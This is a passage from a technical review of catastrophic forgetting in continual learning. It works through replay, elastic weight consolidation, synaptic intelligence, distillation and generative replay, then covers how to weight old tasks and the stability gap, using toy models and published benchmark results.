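| None (starting model) | 59.8 | 32.0 | 87.6 |
| New data only | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| New data and full replay | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |
| New data and one-suite replay | 68.6 | 47.2 | 90.0 |
| New data and targeted replay | 63.2 | 42.8 | 83.6 |

Fine-tuning on the new data alone ruined performance even on the tasks the data was meant to improve. The demonstrations covered only the difficult moments, so the model probably forgot the routine parts of each task. Targeted replay prevented that collapse, but success on the five other tasks was significantly lower than with one-suite replay. The replay buffer therefore needs examples of the skills worth keeping, including those unrelated to the new data. The overall difference between full and one-suite replay could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

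These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they overstate typical performance. With full replay, the success rate ranged from 55.4% to 72.4% over the second half of training and finished at 69.4%.

Karli and Fitzgerald also tested whether EWC could replace the missing data. Trained only on new data, with a very low learning rate and a strong penalty, the model succeeded on 61.4% of attempts. It kept its old skills (90.8%) but didn't improve on the weak tasks (32.0%). The low learning rate alone did about as well, at 62.8% overall. Adding the penalty to targeted replay didn't reliably help, since several versions maintained their performance early in training and then got much worse.

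Some of full replay's advantage over the penalty may come from a change in scaling. The replay runs in the table recalculated the statistics that the model uses to scale the robot's positions and movements, which let the model adapt more to the new demonstrations. The runs on new data alone kept the original statistics. With those statistics, full replay reached only 61.6%, almost the same as the penalty.

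## How can old tasks be scored when none of their data are kept?

Replay works only if someone has kept old examples. Once the old data are gone, the main record of them is the trained network's weights and the outputs it gives for any input. A developer can also train a second network to generate similar examples before deleting the old data. Researchers have used the weights, the outputs and the generated examples to approximate L_old.

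### Elastic weight consolidation

The most direct approach is to penalise the network for moving away from its old weights. A uniform penalty limits new learning more than necessary, because some weights matter much more to the old task than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC penalises the squared distance of each weight from its old value, with a stronger penalty for weights that are more important to the old task.

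The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For tasks A and B with datasets D_A and D_B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, which can be computed from the new data alone. The last term does not depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The middle term is the probability of the weights given only task A's data, and it contains everything those data can contribute.

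Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ*_A, the weights at the end of task A. The slope of the old loss is zero there, so only curvature remains:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ · (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

This is the same expression that measured forgetting after the weights had moved by δ. The matrix H has an entry for every pair of weights, a trillion of them in a network with a million weights. EWC replaces H with a quantity called the Fisher information and keeps only its diagonal, which has one entry per weight. The training objective for task B is then

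L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information on task A. In the strict derivation λ would be the number of examples in task A, but in practice researchers tune it, and it acts as the old-task weight. The Fisher information is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

The average in Fᵢ is taken over old inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the outputs. It is never negative, can be computed from first derivatives alone, and matches the curvature of the loss near a good minimum. Once Fᵢ has been computed for every weight, the old data can be deleted. For one old task, EWC stores two extra numbers per weight.

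The two-weight model is a best case for the penalty. If the squared error is read as a negative log-probability, each weight's Fisher information is twice the square of its input. Task A's input is (1, 0), so F = (2, 0). With λ = 1, the objective on task B is (w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − 1)², which is the sum of the two task losses. Training therefore follows the same path as replay and reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. With a uniform penalty, (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², training would stop at (⅔, −⅓), with a squared error of 0.11 on each task.

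The diagonal approximation works badly if the tasks come in the opposite order. The starting weights (0, 0) already solve task B. Its full Fisher matrix has a 2 in all four places, and because of the off-diagonal entries, raising w₁ carries no penalty if w₂ falls by the same amount. EWC discards those entries and penalises each weight separately, so with λ = 1, learning task A ends at (0.5, 0), with an error of 0.25 on both tasks. Changing λ lowers one error only by raising the other. The full matrix would have allowed (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

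Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

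### Counting early tasks more than once

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions for both A and B, using either two EWC penalties or a single penalty equal to their sum. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) objected that this counts task A's data twice. The penalty for A was already pulling the network towards A's solution while it learned B, so a penalty around B's solution already includes A.

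Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and tasks A, B and C have losses ½θ², ½(θ − 6)² and ½(θ − 9)². The joint loss is lowest at 5, the average of 0, 6 and 9. With EWC, training on A ends at 0, and training on B with a penalty centred on 0 ends at 3. Training on C with penalties centred on 0 and 3 then ends at (9 + 0 + 3)/3 = 4. Because the 3 was already a compromise between A and B, this counts A one and a half times and B only half. Replacing the two penalties with their sum, which is centred on 1.5, gives the same result.

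The remedy is a single penalty around the latest solution, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added up. In the example, this penalty is centred on 3 and has strength 2, so learning C ends at (9 + 2·3)/3 = 5, the joint optimum. The general form is

½ · Σᵢ (Σ_t λ_t · F_t,ᵢ) · (θᵢ − θ*_latest,ᵢ)²

where t runs over the earlier tasks. It needs the same storage however many tasks there are. Huszár also points out that experiments might never reveal the bias, because tuning λ separately for each task can hide it.

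Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned this into "online EWC". After each task they update the running Fisher values by F* ← γF* + F, where a γ below 1 gradually weakens the penalty for older tasks. They also rescale each task's Fisher values, because tasks on which the network answers more confidently would otherwise get more protection.

The single penalty is exact in the example because the losses are quadratic. In a real network, the old Fisher values go out of date as the weights change. When Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on five shuffled-digit tasks, separate penalties preserved the first task better than the single penalty did, as expected from the separate penalties' bias towards early tasks. On 50 handwritten alphabets learned in turn, online EWC averaged 70.0% accuracy, the original EWC 67.3% and plain fine-tuning 26.2%. The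 difference between the two EWC versions was within the variation between task orders. Online EWC stored 446,000 numbers, compared with 11.1 million for the original.

### Measuring a weight's importance

Fisher information describes the network at the end of a task. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead measures importance during training. Each step changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change in the weight. Adding up each weight's share over the whole task, with the sign reversed, gives ωₖ, the part of the fall in the loss that came from weight k. Its importance is

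Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ)

where Δₖ is how far the weight moved in total and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These importances add up over tasks, and the penalty is c · Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)², where θ̃ₖ is the weight's value at the end of the last task and c sets the strength.

In the two-weight model, learning task A moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss by 1, so w₁ has an importance of about 1 and w₂ has none. With c = 1, the penalty again reproduces A's loss. But if task B comes first, the initial weights already solve it and don't move during training, so synaptic intelligence does not protect them.

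Researchers also compute the Fisher information in different ways and rarely say which. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the exact calculation with common shortcuts, one of which uses only the correct label instead of averaging over the network's predictions. In the two-weight model, the error on A is zero after training, so the gradient for the correct label is also zero, and so would be the penalty. In a two-class classifier that gives the right label a probability of 0.99, this shortcut gives a value about 100 times smaller than the exact calculation.

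A larger λ can make up for much of this. Two popular software libraries use a cruder shortcut, which squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's, and the best λ for it was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. Copying a λ from another paper is therefore risky. Van de Ven tested all the versions on CIFAR-10, split into five two-class tasks, with the network told which task each image belonged to. EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation, 84.6% when that calculation used only 500 old images, and 83.3–83.4% with the two shortcuts, compared with 69.5% for training without a penalty. A well-tuned shortcut thus loses little accuracy.

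*Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the extra computation by reusing the squared gradients that the optimiser already accumulates during training. This worked slightly better than using the Fisher information on three benchmarks. In all three, the network was told which task each input came from, because EWC was known to do poorly otherwise.

### Distillation on the new inputs

Penalties on weights protect the network's outputs only indirectly. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) protect the outputs themselves. Before training on a new task, they run each new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. They then add outputs for the new labels, train only those for a while, and finally train the whole network on

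L = L_new + λ · L_old, with L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ · log ŷ′ᵢ

L_new is the usual classification loss. In L_old, y′ᵢ comes from the recorded probability of old label i and ŷ′ᵢ from the network's current one. Both are softened by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the unlikely labels have more influence. Li and Hoiem mostly use λ = 1.

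The method needs no old images, but it keeps the old-task outputs steady only on new images. This also protects the outputs on old images if the two sets are similar. Otherwise, the network can match every recorded output and still change its answers on the old task.

Distillation preserved old-task accuracy less well when the new images looked less like the old ones. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, next learned PASCAL VOC, which has similar labels. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points with distillation and 1.7 with plain fine-tuning. When the new task was handwritten digits, ImageNet accuracy fell by 7.3 points with distillation and 10.1 with fine-tuning, but only 0.1 with joint training. The network could therefore have learned both tasks, but the digits were poor stand-ins for photographs. Distillation also improved accuracy on most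 of the new tasks, probably because the recorded outputs discouraged overfitting.

The problem appears in the two-weight model when distillation uses squared error. After task A, the model outputs 1 on task B's input, (1, 1). Training on B with λ = 1 then minimises (w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Both terms depend only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent still changes the weights equally and stops at (0.75, −0.25). The penalty halves the movement but does not direct it towards (1, −1), because the loss contains no information that task A depends on w₁ alone.

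### Replay from a generative model

Another option is to make new examples of the old tasks. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, train a "solver" that does the tasks together with a generator that produces images like those it was trained on. When a new task arrives, the method works as follows:

1. The old generator produces images resembling those from the earlier tasks.
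2. The old solver labels them.
3. A new solver trains on a mixture of real new examples and generated old ones.
4. A new generator trains on the same mixture of images, so that it can later reproduce all the tasks so far.

The solver's loss for task t is

L(θ) = r · E[ℓ(S_θ(x), y)] + (1 − r) · E[ℓ(S_θ(x′), S_old(x′))]

where x and y are new images and their labels, x′ is a generated image, S_θ is the new solver, S_old is the old one and ℓ is the classification loss. The second term is distillation on imitated old inputs. The mixing ratio r sets the balance, and r = 1/t gives every task the same weight as in the joint loss.

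The method is only as good as its generator. On handwritten digits, Shin and colleagues passed knowledge through a chain of five solvers, of which only the first saw real data. Accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%. Results were worse on photographs of house numbers, which are harder to imitate. Errors can also build up, because each generator learns partly from its predecessor's output. (A language model can be its own generator, since it can write text like its training data.)

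### How they compared on Split-MNIST

Hsu, Liu and colleagues compared these methods in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. All the methods used the same small network, and the distillation and generative replay results came from *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019). The table shows average percent accuracy across all five tasks after training on the last one. Adam and Adagrad are standard optimisers, used here without protection against forgetting.

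| Method | Task given | Shared labels | New labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Uniform penalty | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Distillation on new inputs | 99.6 | 71.0 | 24.2 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| Replay of 1,100 stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
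| Joint training | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

With the task given, every method looked good. With shared labels, where guessing scores 50%, EWC was less than four points better than Adam. Adagrad, which takes smaller steps on weights that have had large gradients, nearly matched EWC without any penalty, and the uniform penalty did better than both. With new labels per task, EWC and synaptic intelligence were no better than no protection, at about the 20% that a network gets by recognising only the last two classes. (In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) later beat hand-designed methods on this benchmark, without replay, by training the learning procedure itself.)

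### Why penalties cannot separate the classes

The penalties fail here because their quadratic approximation is least accurate where accuracy matters most. Suppose the network has learned 0s and 1s and gives the label "2" a probability of 0.0001 on an image of a 0. For a weight leading into the "2" output, the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the square of the weight's input activation, where p is the probability of "2". This is close to zero, so EWC barely penalizes changes to the weight.

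The second task contains only 2s and 3s. The easiest way to lower its loss is to raise those two outputs for every image, and the task has no 0s or 1s on which this would increase the loss. On images of a 0, the true loss stays almost flat at first, then climbs steeply once the score for "2" catches up with the score for "0". The penalty was computed on the flat part, so it doesn't account for the climb. If the "2" output didn't exist during the first task, the old loss never included that comparison.

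A stronger penalty on the other weights doesn't solve this, because the network still never trains on 0s and 2s together. Distillation on new inputs has a similar problem, since it records how the old network responds to 2s and 3s but never trains the new one on a 0. Generative replay mixes imitation 0s with real 2s, so the loss penalises confusing them. The images matter as well as the labels. When Shin and colleagues replaced the generated images with random noise, still labelled by the old solver, the network forgot the earlier digits. Van de Ven and Tolias concluded that replay seems to be required when the network must work out the task for itself.

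Khilar (2026), in *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem*, traces the weakness of EWC and synaptic intelligence to their importance values, which describe weights but not the inputs a task used. On a toy benchmark, EWC scored 0.72, synaptic intelligence 0.70 and replay 0.94. A method that protects the network's function in the region of input space used by old tasks matched replay without storing data, but it has not been tested on anything larger.

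### Combining a penalty with generated examples

Penalties may still be useful alongside generated examples if they use a better approximation than the diagonal. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed the full Fisher matrix of one small enough to allow it. The diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, about as bad as replacing the matrix with zeros, because almost all the curvature was in the off-diagonal entries.

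When the noise is strong, the gradients from different images point along nearly the same line. The Fisher matrix is then approximately α · u uᵀ, where u is the average gradient and α is a scaling factor, and the penalty becomes

(λ/2) · α · (u · (θ − θ*))²

This restricts movement along u and leaves every perpendicular direction free. Task B in the two-weight model has exactly this structure, with u = (1, 1) and α = 2, so this penalty would have allowed the solution that the diagonal penalty blocked. It takes no more memory to store than the diagonal.

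Wang and colleagues combined this penalty with generated images and distillation from the previous model. The replay helps the model find weights that suit all the tasks, and the penalty limits the drift caused by flaws in the generated images. When models learned to generate new classes of images in sequence, the combination nearly eliminated forgetting on handwritten digits and small images of clothing. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the longest sequence, it cut forgetting by more than half compared with replay alone or with a diagonal penalty.

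## How much weight should old tasks get?

Replay, weight penalties and distillation all leave the developer to choose the old-task weight λ. A model with a single weight w shows what that number controls. Suppose the new task's loss is L_new = w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the old task's loss is L_old = (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The combined loss, w² + λ(w − 1)², has its minimum where its slope, 2w + 2λ(w − 1), is zero:

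w = λ / (1 + λ)

| λ | w | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 lowers the old loss by 0.24 and raises the new loss by 0.56. At each minimum, lowering the old loss slightly further raises the new loss by about λ times as much. At w = 0.9, the minimum for λ = 9, lowering the old loss by another 0.001 would raise the new loss by about 0.009.

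A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution has a lower loss on one task without a higher loss on the other. The pairs of losses for these solutions form the Pareto front. In this example, every w from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. w = 1.2 is not, because its loss is 0.04 on the old task and 1.44 on the new one, while w = 0.8 has the same loss on the old task and only 0.64 on the new one.

Changing λ moves the model along the front but doesn't change the front itself. In the earlier two-weight model, the front was a single point because one pair of weights solved both tasks. A larger network or a better training method might lower both losses at once.

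A weighted sum can also miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose only three models are available, with new and old losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are Pareto optimal, but no λ selects the middle one, because one of the other two always has a lower weighted sum.

### Equal weight for every task

If every task should count equally, λ should equal k, the number of old tasks, as it does in the joint loss. The new task then gets 1/(k + 1) of the total weight, and the old tasks share the remaining k/(k + 1). The new task's share is half with one old task, a fifth with four, and 1% with 99.

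Equal weighting can leave a high loss on a new task that conflicts with the others. Suppose nine old tasks all have the loss (w − 1)² and the new one has the loss w². Then λ = 9 and the model ends at w = 0.9. The average loss over the ten tasks is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at w = 0.5, but the new task accounts for nine-tenths of the total.

Keeping λ constant gives a different balance, which depends on how the method represents the old tasks. A replay buffer that samples all old tasks evenly splits the old share evenly among them. In generative replay, the previous model represents all the old tasks together, so each update shrinks all their shares. If the old share is always s, a task learned m updates ago keeps a share of s^m · (1 − s), except the first task, which keeps s^m. With s = 0.5 and five tasks, the final shares from first to last are 6.25%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. With s = 0.9,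 the first task keeps 66% and the newest gets 10%.

Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, derive this decay and test the equal-task rule. They work with models that turn random noise into realistic data by moving it in many small steps, and the network learns the velocity at each point along the way. Instead of generating finished examples, trajectory replay stops the old model at a random intermediate time and trains the new model to match the old model's velocity there. Its loss is

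s · (mismatch with the old model's velocity) + (1 − s) · (mismatch with the new data's velocity)

where s = λ/(1 + λ). They prove that the ideal solution generates old and new data in exactly the proportions s and 1 − s. In a test with two clusters of points, the generated proportions matched s at all five values tried, from 0.1 to 0.9.

They then trained a model on five clusters arranged in a ring, one after another. An adaptive search repeated each update with six values of s and kept the model whose output was closest to an even mixture of the clusters seen so far. At every update it chose a value close to k/(k + 1). This is weak evidence for the rule, because the search rewarded an even mixture, which is what the rule produces, and the six candidates included the rule's exact value for each of the four updates. Palma and colleagues say that the agreement validates the search but doesn't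 distinguish it from the rule.

On images, the search again stayed near the rule for two sequences of five tasks, one of clothing and one of CIFAR-10 photographs. It strayed from the rule on a three-task ImageNet sequence, but that sequence had only two updates and the results varied widely between runs. The Fréchet inception distance measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, and is lower when they are more alike. On CIFAR-10 the search scored better than the equal-task rule (31.4 against 38.6), but the rule produced the ten classes in slightly more even proportions. On ImageNet the two scored almost the same (70.0 and 70.4).

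With ordinary generative replay, the search chose a weight for old tasks well below the one the equal-task rule gives. On CIFAR-10 the rule did much worse, scoring 92.4 against 43.3 for the searched weight (lower is better). Palma and colleagues suggest that the replayed images were too poor to be weighted like real data. How well equal weighting works therefore depends on how closely the substitute for L_old matches it.

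### Sensitivity to λ in a navigation model

The rule λ = k also assumes that L_old and L_new are the same kind of loss on the same scale. Many methods instead weigh a classification loss against a distance between weights or activations, so a value of λ chosen for one method is of little use in another, as the different versions of EWC showed.

In *C-NAV*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a few values of this weight in a model that steers a simulated robot through unfamiliar buildings to find a named object. The model first learned 12 kinds of object and then three more in each of three later stages. One part of the old-task term keeps the network's internal features close to those of the previous version, and the other replays stored features with the correct movements. The table shows the percentage of successful searches over all the kinds of object learned so far.

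| λ | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 25.3 |

Scores for λ = 1 and λ = 5 never differed by more than two points, so a fairly wide range of values gave similar results. With λ = 10, the model did reasonably well until the last stage, when its performance collapsed. A test after two or three tasks would not have revealed the problem.

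Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model being too constrained to learn the new objects, but performance on the old objects probably fell too. Only three of the 21 kinds of object were new in stage 4. If the 11.5-point loss came from these alone, the model with λ = 5 must have found them on about 81% of attempts, more than twice its overall rate.

On a second benchmark, with λ = 5, their model found 42.6% of old objects and 63.3% of new ones after the last stage. Replaying complete recorded demonstrations did worse on old objects (32.9%) but better on new ones (68.4%). Averaging the weights of the old and new models did worse than both other methods on old objects (25.1%) and new ones (21.8%).

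### Choosing λ without the old data

Researchers often choose λ by training on the whole sequence with several values and keeping the one with the best final average. A learner in use can't do this, because it would need test examples from tasks whose data it no longer has and would have to know the later tasks before setting λ for the earlier ones. If it could keep enough old examples to tune λ, it could also have trained on them. The adaptive search in trajectory replay also depends on old data, because it scores each candidate on validation data from every task so far.

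De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, propose a procedure that needs only the new task's data:

1. Train a copy of the network on the new task with no protection for old tasks, trying several learning rates, and record the best accuracy on held-out new data.
2. Go back to the old network and train it with the chosen method, starting from a very high λ.
3. If accuracy on the new task falls short of the recorded best by more than a fixed tolerance, lower λ by a fixed factor and train again from the old network.
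4. Stop at the first λ that meets the tolerance.

For example, if unprotected training reaches 90% and the tolerated drop is a fifth of that, the procedure accepts the first λ that gives at least 72%. In the one-weight model, suppose a new-task loss of up to 0.25 is acceptable and λ starts at 8. The new loss is 0.79 at λ = 8, 0.64 at 4, 0.44 at 2 and 0.25 at 1, so the procedure stops at λ = 1 without computing the old loss.

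The developer still has to choose the tolerance, but unlike λ, it means the same thing for every method. The procedure also assumes that the highest acceptable λ is best for the old tasks. Stage 4 of the navigation experiment suggests that this assumption can be wrong, since the highest λ gave the worst result overall and probably hurt performance on the old objects as well.

### Objectives that change the balance

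Another approach is to train one network to cover a range of trade-offs and choose among them later. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Continual Learning*, do this with a network that takes two preference values as an extra input, α₁ for old tasks and α₂ for the new one. A small second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the preferences into the weights of the output layer, while all the earlier layers are shared. Training draws random preferences for each batch and minimises the average of

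α₁ · L_replay + α₂ · L_new

In the one-weight model, this would amount to learning the formula w = λ/(1 + λ) instead of a single value of w.

At test time, the method draws several preferences for each image and uses the most confident prediction (the one with the lowest entropy). This needs no old data beyond the replay buffer, but it assumes that confident predictions are more likely to be correct, and a network biased towards new classes can be confidently wrong about old ones.

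Lai and colleagues compared it with other methods in class-incremental learning. When the network saw each new example once, it averaged 60.0% accuracy on five CIFAR-10 tasks, compared with 33.1% for plain replay, 50.3% for DER++ and 58.4% for the strongest competitor. With repeated passes over each task, its lead over plain replay shrank to 5.5 points (69.6% against 64.1%). On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with repeated passes, it averaged 28.8%, below two other methods at about 30%.

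These results don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing a balance for each image. Training on many weightings may also act as a regulariser, and Lai and colleagues compare it to data augmentation. The developer must still choose the distribution that the method draws its preferences from.

Other methods keep a single balance and add a term for plasticity. In Kim, Noci and colleagues, in *Achieving a Better Stability-Plasticity Trade-off via Auxiliary Networks in Continual Learning*, the extra term comes from an auxiliary network, which is a copy of the old network trained on the new task and free to forget. The main network then trains on

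L = L_new + Ω(θ; θ_old, λ) + Ω(θ; θ_aux, λ_a)

where Ω is whatever penalty or distillation loss the original method uses. The first Ω pulls the network towards the old network and the second towards the auxiliary one. With EWC, for instance, each penalty uses its own Fisher information.

In the one-weight model, the auxiliary network would end at w = 0. With squared penalties, the loss becomes w² + λ(w − 1)² + λ_a · w², which is lowest at w = λ/(1 + λ + λ_a). Setting λ = 9 and λ_a = 8 gives w = 0.5, the same as λ = 1 without the extra term. The new term only offsets part of λ's effect and doesn't improve the front. It can do more in a real network, where the two penalties may protect different weights.

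Kim and colleagues report gains of 1–3%. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with the task identity given, the extra term raised EWC from 58.1% to 60.9% and distillation on the new inputs (Learning without Forgetting) from 78.9% to 79.4%. They had already tuned λ for the original methods, so the gains aren't simply a correction for a badly chosen λ. But the extended methods had one more setting to tune, and they concede that searching for both takes a lot of computation and that results can depend on the range searched.

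*Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar objective but keeps the total training time unchanged. Its method, Flashback Learning, first trains the old network on the new task for a few epochs (passes through the data) and stores what the network has learned. It then resets the network to its old weights and trains it for the remaining epochs with an extra loss term that pulls it towards the stored result. When Flashback Learning extends a replay method that stores old logits, the combined loss pulls the network towards a weighted average of those logits and the ones from the short first phase. Flashback Learning needs about twice as much memory as the method it extends.

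In class-incremental learning, the plasticity term helped most with a version of distillation, raising accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks by 4.9 points, from 16.2% to 21.1%. It made almost no difference to online EWC on CIFAR-10, which scored 19.5% with and without it. A plasticity term can't make up for an old-task term that never compares old classes with new ones.

Mahmoodi and colleagues also report beating the auxiliary-network method, but they took its scores from the original paper, where the underlying baselines differed. In their table, the LUCIR baseline scored 63.2% on its own and 60.2% with the auxiliary network, even though adding the network improved LUCIR by about four points in the original paper's experiments.

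### Should every task count equally?

All these methods assume that old tasks are always worth keeping, an assumption Grossberg did not make. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2025) question it in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They judge an agent by its average reward over a long future, subject to a limit on its computation. Remembering something is useful only if the agent will need it again, and an agent with limited resources must give up something else to remember it, so it makes sense to forget what will not recur.

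The best λ depends on how often each task will appear in future inputs. If the old task will make up a tenth of them and the new task the rest, the expected future loss in the one-weight model is 0.9 · w² + 0.1 · (w − 1)². Setting λ = 1/9 minimizes this loss, giving w = 0.1 and a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.25 under equal weighting. If recent tasks are the most likely to return, it might be desirable for old tasks to fade, as they do under a constant λ.

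It is rarely clear in advance which tasks will recur. Frequency is also a poor guide when some mistakes are more serious than others, since a driving system may meet ice only once a year and still needs to handle it. The weights should therefore reflect both how often a task will return and how much a failure on it would matter, but neither can be read directly from the training data. Equal weighting is still a guess about the future, but it is a reasonable default when nobody has better estimates.

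## Why can old tasks suffer even when the loss counts them fully?

The weight on the old-task loss determines which solution training aims for, but not the path the network's parameters take to get there. Testing only at the end of each task misses what happens along that path. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after a new task began, then partly recovered. They called this temporary drop the stability gap.

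### Testing after every update

De Lange and colleagues trained networks with replay on four sequences of tasks. Three were class-incremental: Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes each, and Split-MiniImageNet, with 20 tasks of five classes each. In the fourth, Mini-DomainNet, the 126 labels stayed the same while the style of the images changed, for example from clip art to paintings.

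Their main measure, average minimum accuracy or min-ACC, takes the lowest accuracy on each old task at any test since the network finished learning it, and averages these low points over the old tasks. Worst-case accuracy adds the newest task, the k-th:

WC-ACC = (1/k) · (accuracy on the newest task) + (1 − 1/k) · min-ACC

A third measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest fall within a fixed number of consecutive tests, so it also works when tasks have no clear boundaries.

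The table shows min-ACC in percent, depending on how often the network was tested.

| Sequence | Every update | Every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 73.0 | 91.3 |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Split-MiniImageNet | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6 | 15.8 |

On Split-MNIST, most of the drop was over within 100 updates, so the less frequent tests missed it. On Split-MiniImageNet, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, although accuracy on nearly every old task had fallen close to zero at some point. Worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, which implies that the network scored a little over 70% on the newest task and close to zero on the others at their lowest points.

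Min-ACC is a harsh measure because accuracy on different old tasks can reach its lowest point at different times, so the network may never have been that bad at all of them at once. Min-ACC also counts both temporary and lasting forgetting, which can be told apart only from the full accuracy curves.

The drop was larger when the tasks differed more. With three tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated a fixed angle further than the last, raising that angle from 10° to 80° lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

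### Why the first steps ignore the old task

With replay, each update follows a weighted sum of two gradients:

g = α · g_new + (1 − α) · g_old

When a new task begins, the network has already fitted the old one, so the old task's gradient, g_old, is close to zero. The first update is then about −η · α · g_new. The old task's weight in the loss makes this step shorter but barely affects its direction. As the weights move away from the old solution, g_old grows and pulls them back. De Lange and colleagues measured this on Split-MNIST, where the gradient from the stored examples was very small just after each switch and then rose. Replay therefore preserves old skills partly by relearning what the first updates damaged.

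The two-weight model has a stability gap too. With replay, its error on task A jumped to 0.25 after one step before falling back almost to zero, although the buffer held all of task A's data. Even with extremely small steps, the error on A rises to about 0.08 before it falls again. Yet changing only w₂ would solve task B without affecting A.

Other old-task terms have the same weakness. The penalties in EWC and synaptic intelligence have zero gradient at the old weights, and distillation has zero gradient until the outputs start to change. De Lange and colleagues found the gap with all three methods. On Split-MNIST, they also found a larger gap with GEM than with replay, which they could not fully explain. GEM might have been expected to avoid the gap, because it checks the angle between gradients and not their size, so even a tiny old-task gradient can block a harmful step.

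### Training on all the data

If the gap came from a poor approximation of the old loss, a larger buffer would close it. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested this by training the network, during each task, on all the data from every task so far. They used the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each containing five classes, and put one class from each category into each of five tasks. The network always had to name the category, so one task might show it sharks and another trout, both labelled as fish.

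Accuracy on the first task still fell severely each time a new task began, so a better approximation of the joint loss cannot remove the gap by itself. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers in continual learning have to consider how to optimise as well as what to optimise.

This advice is useful only if a better route exists, and earlier research suggests that one usually does. It found that separately trained solutions are often connected by simple paths of low loss, and that when joint training starts from an old solution, the old loss stays low along the straight line to the new solution.

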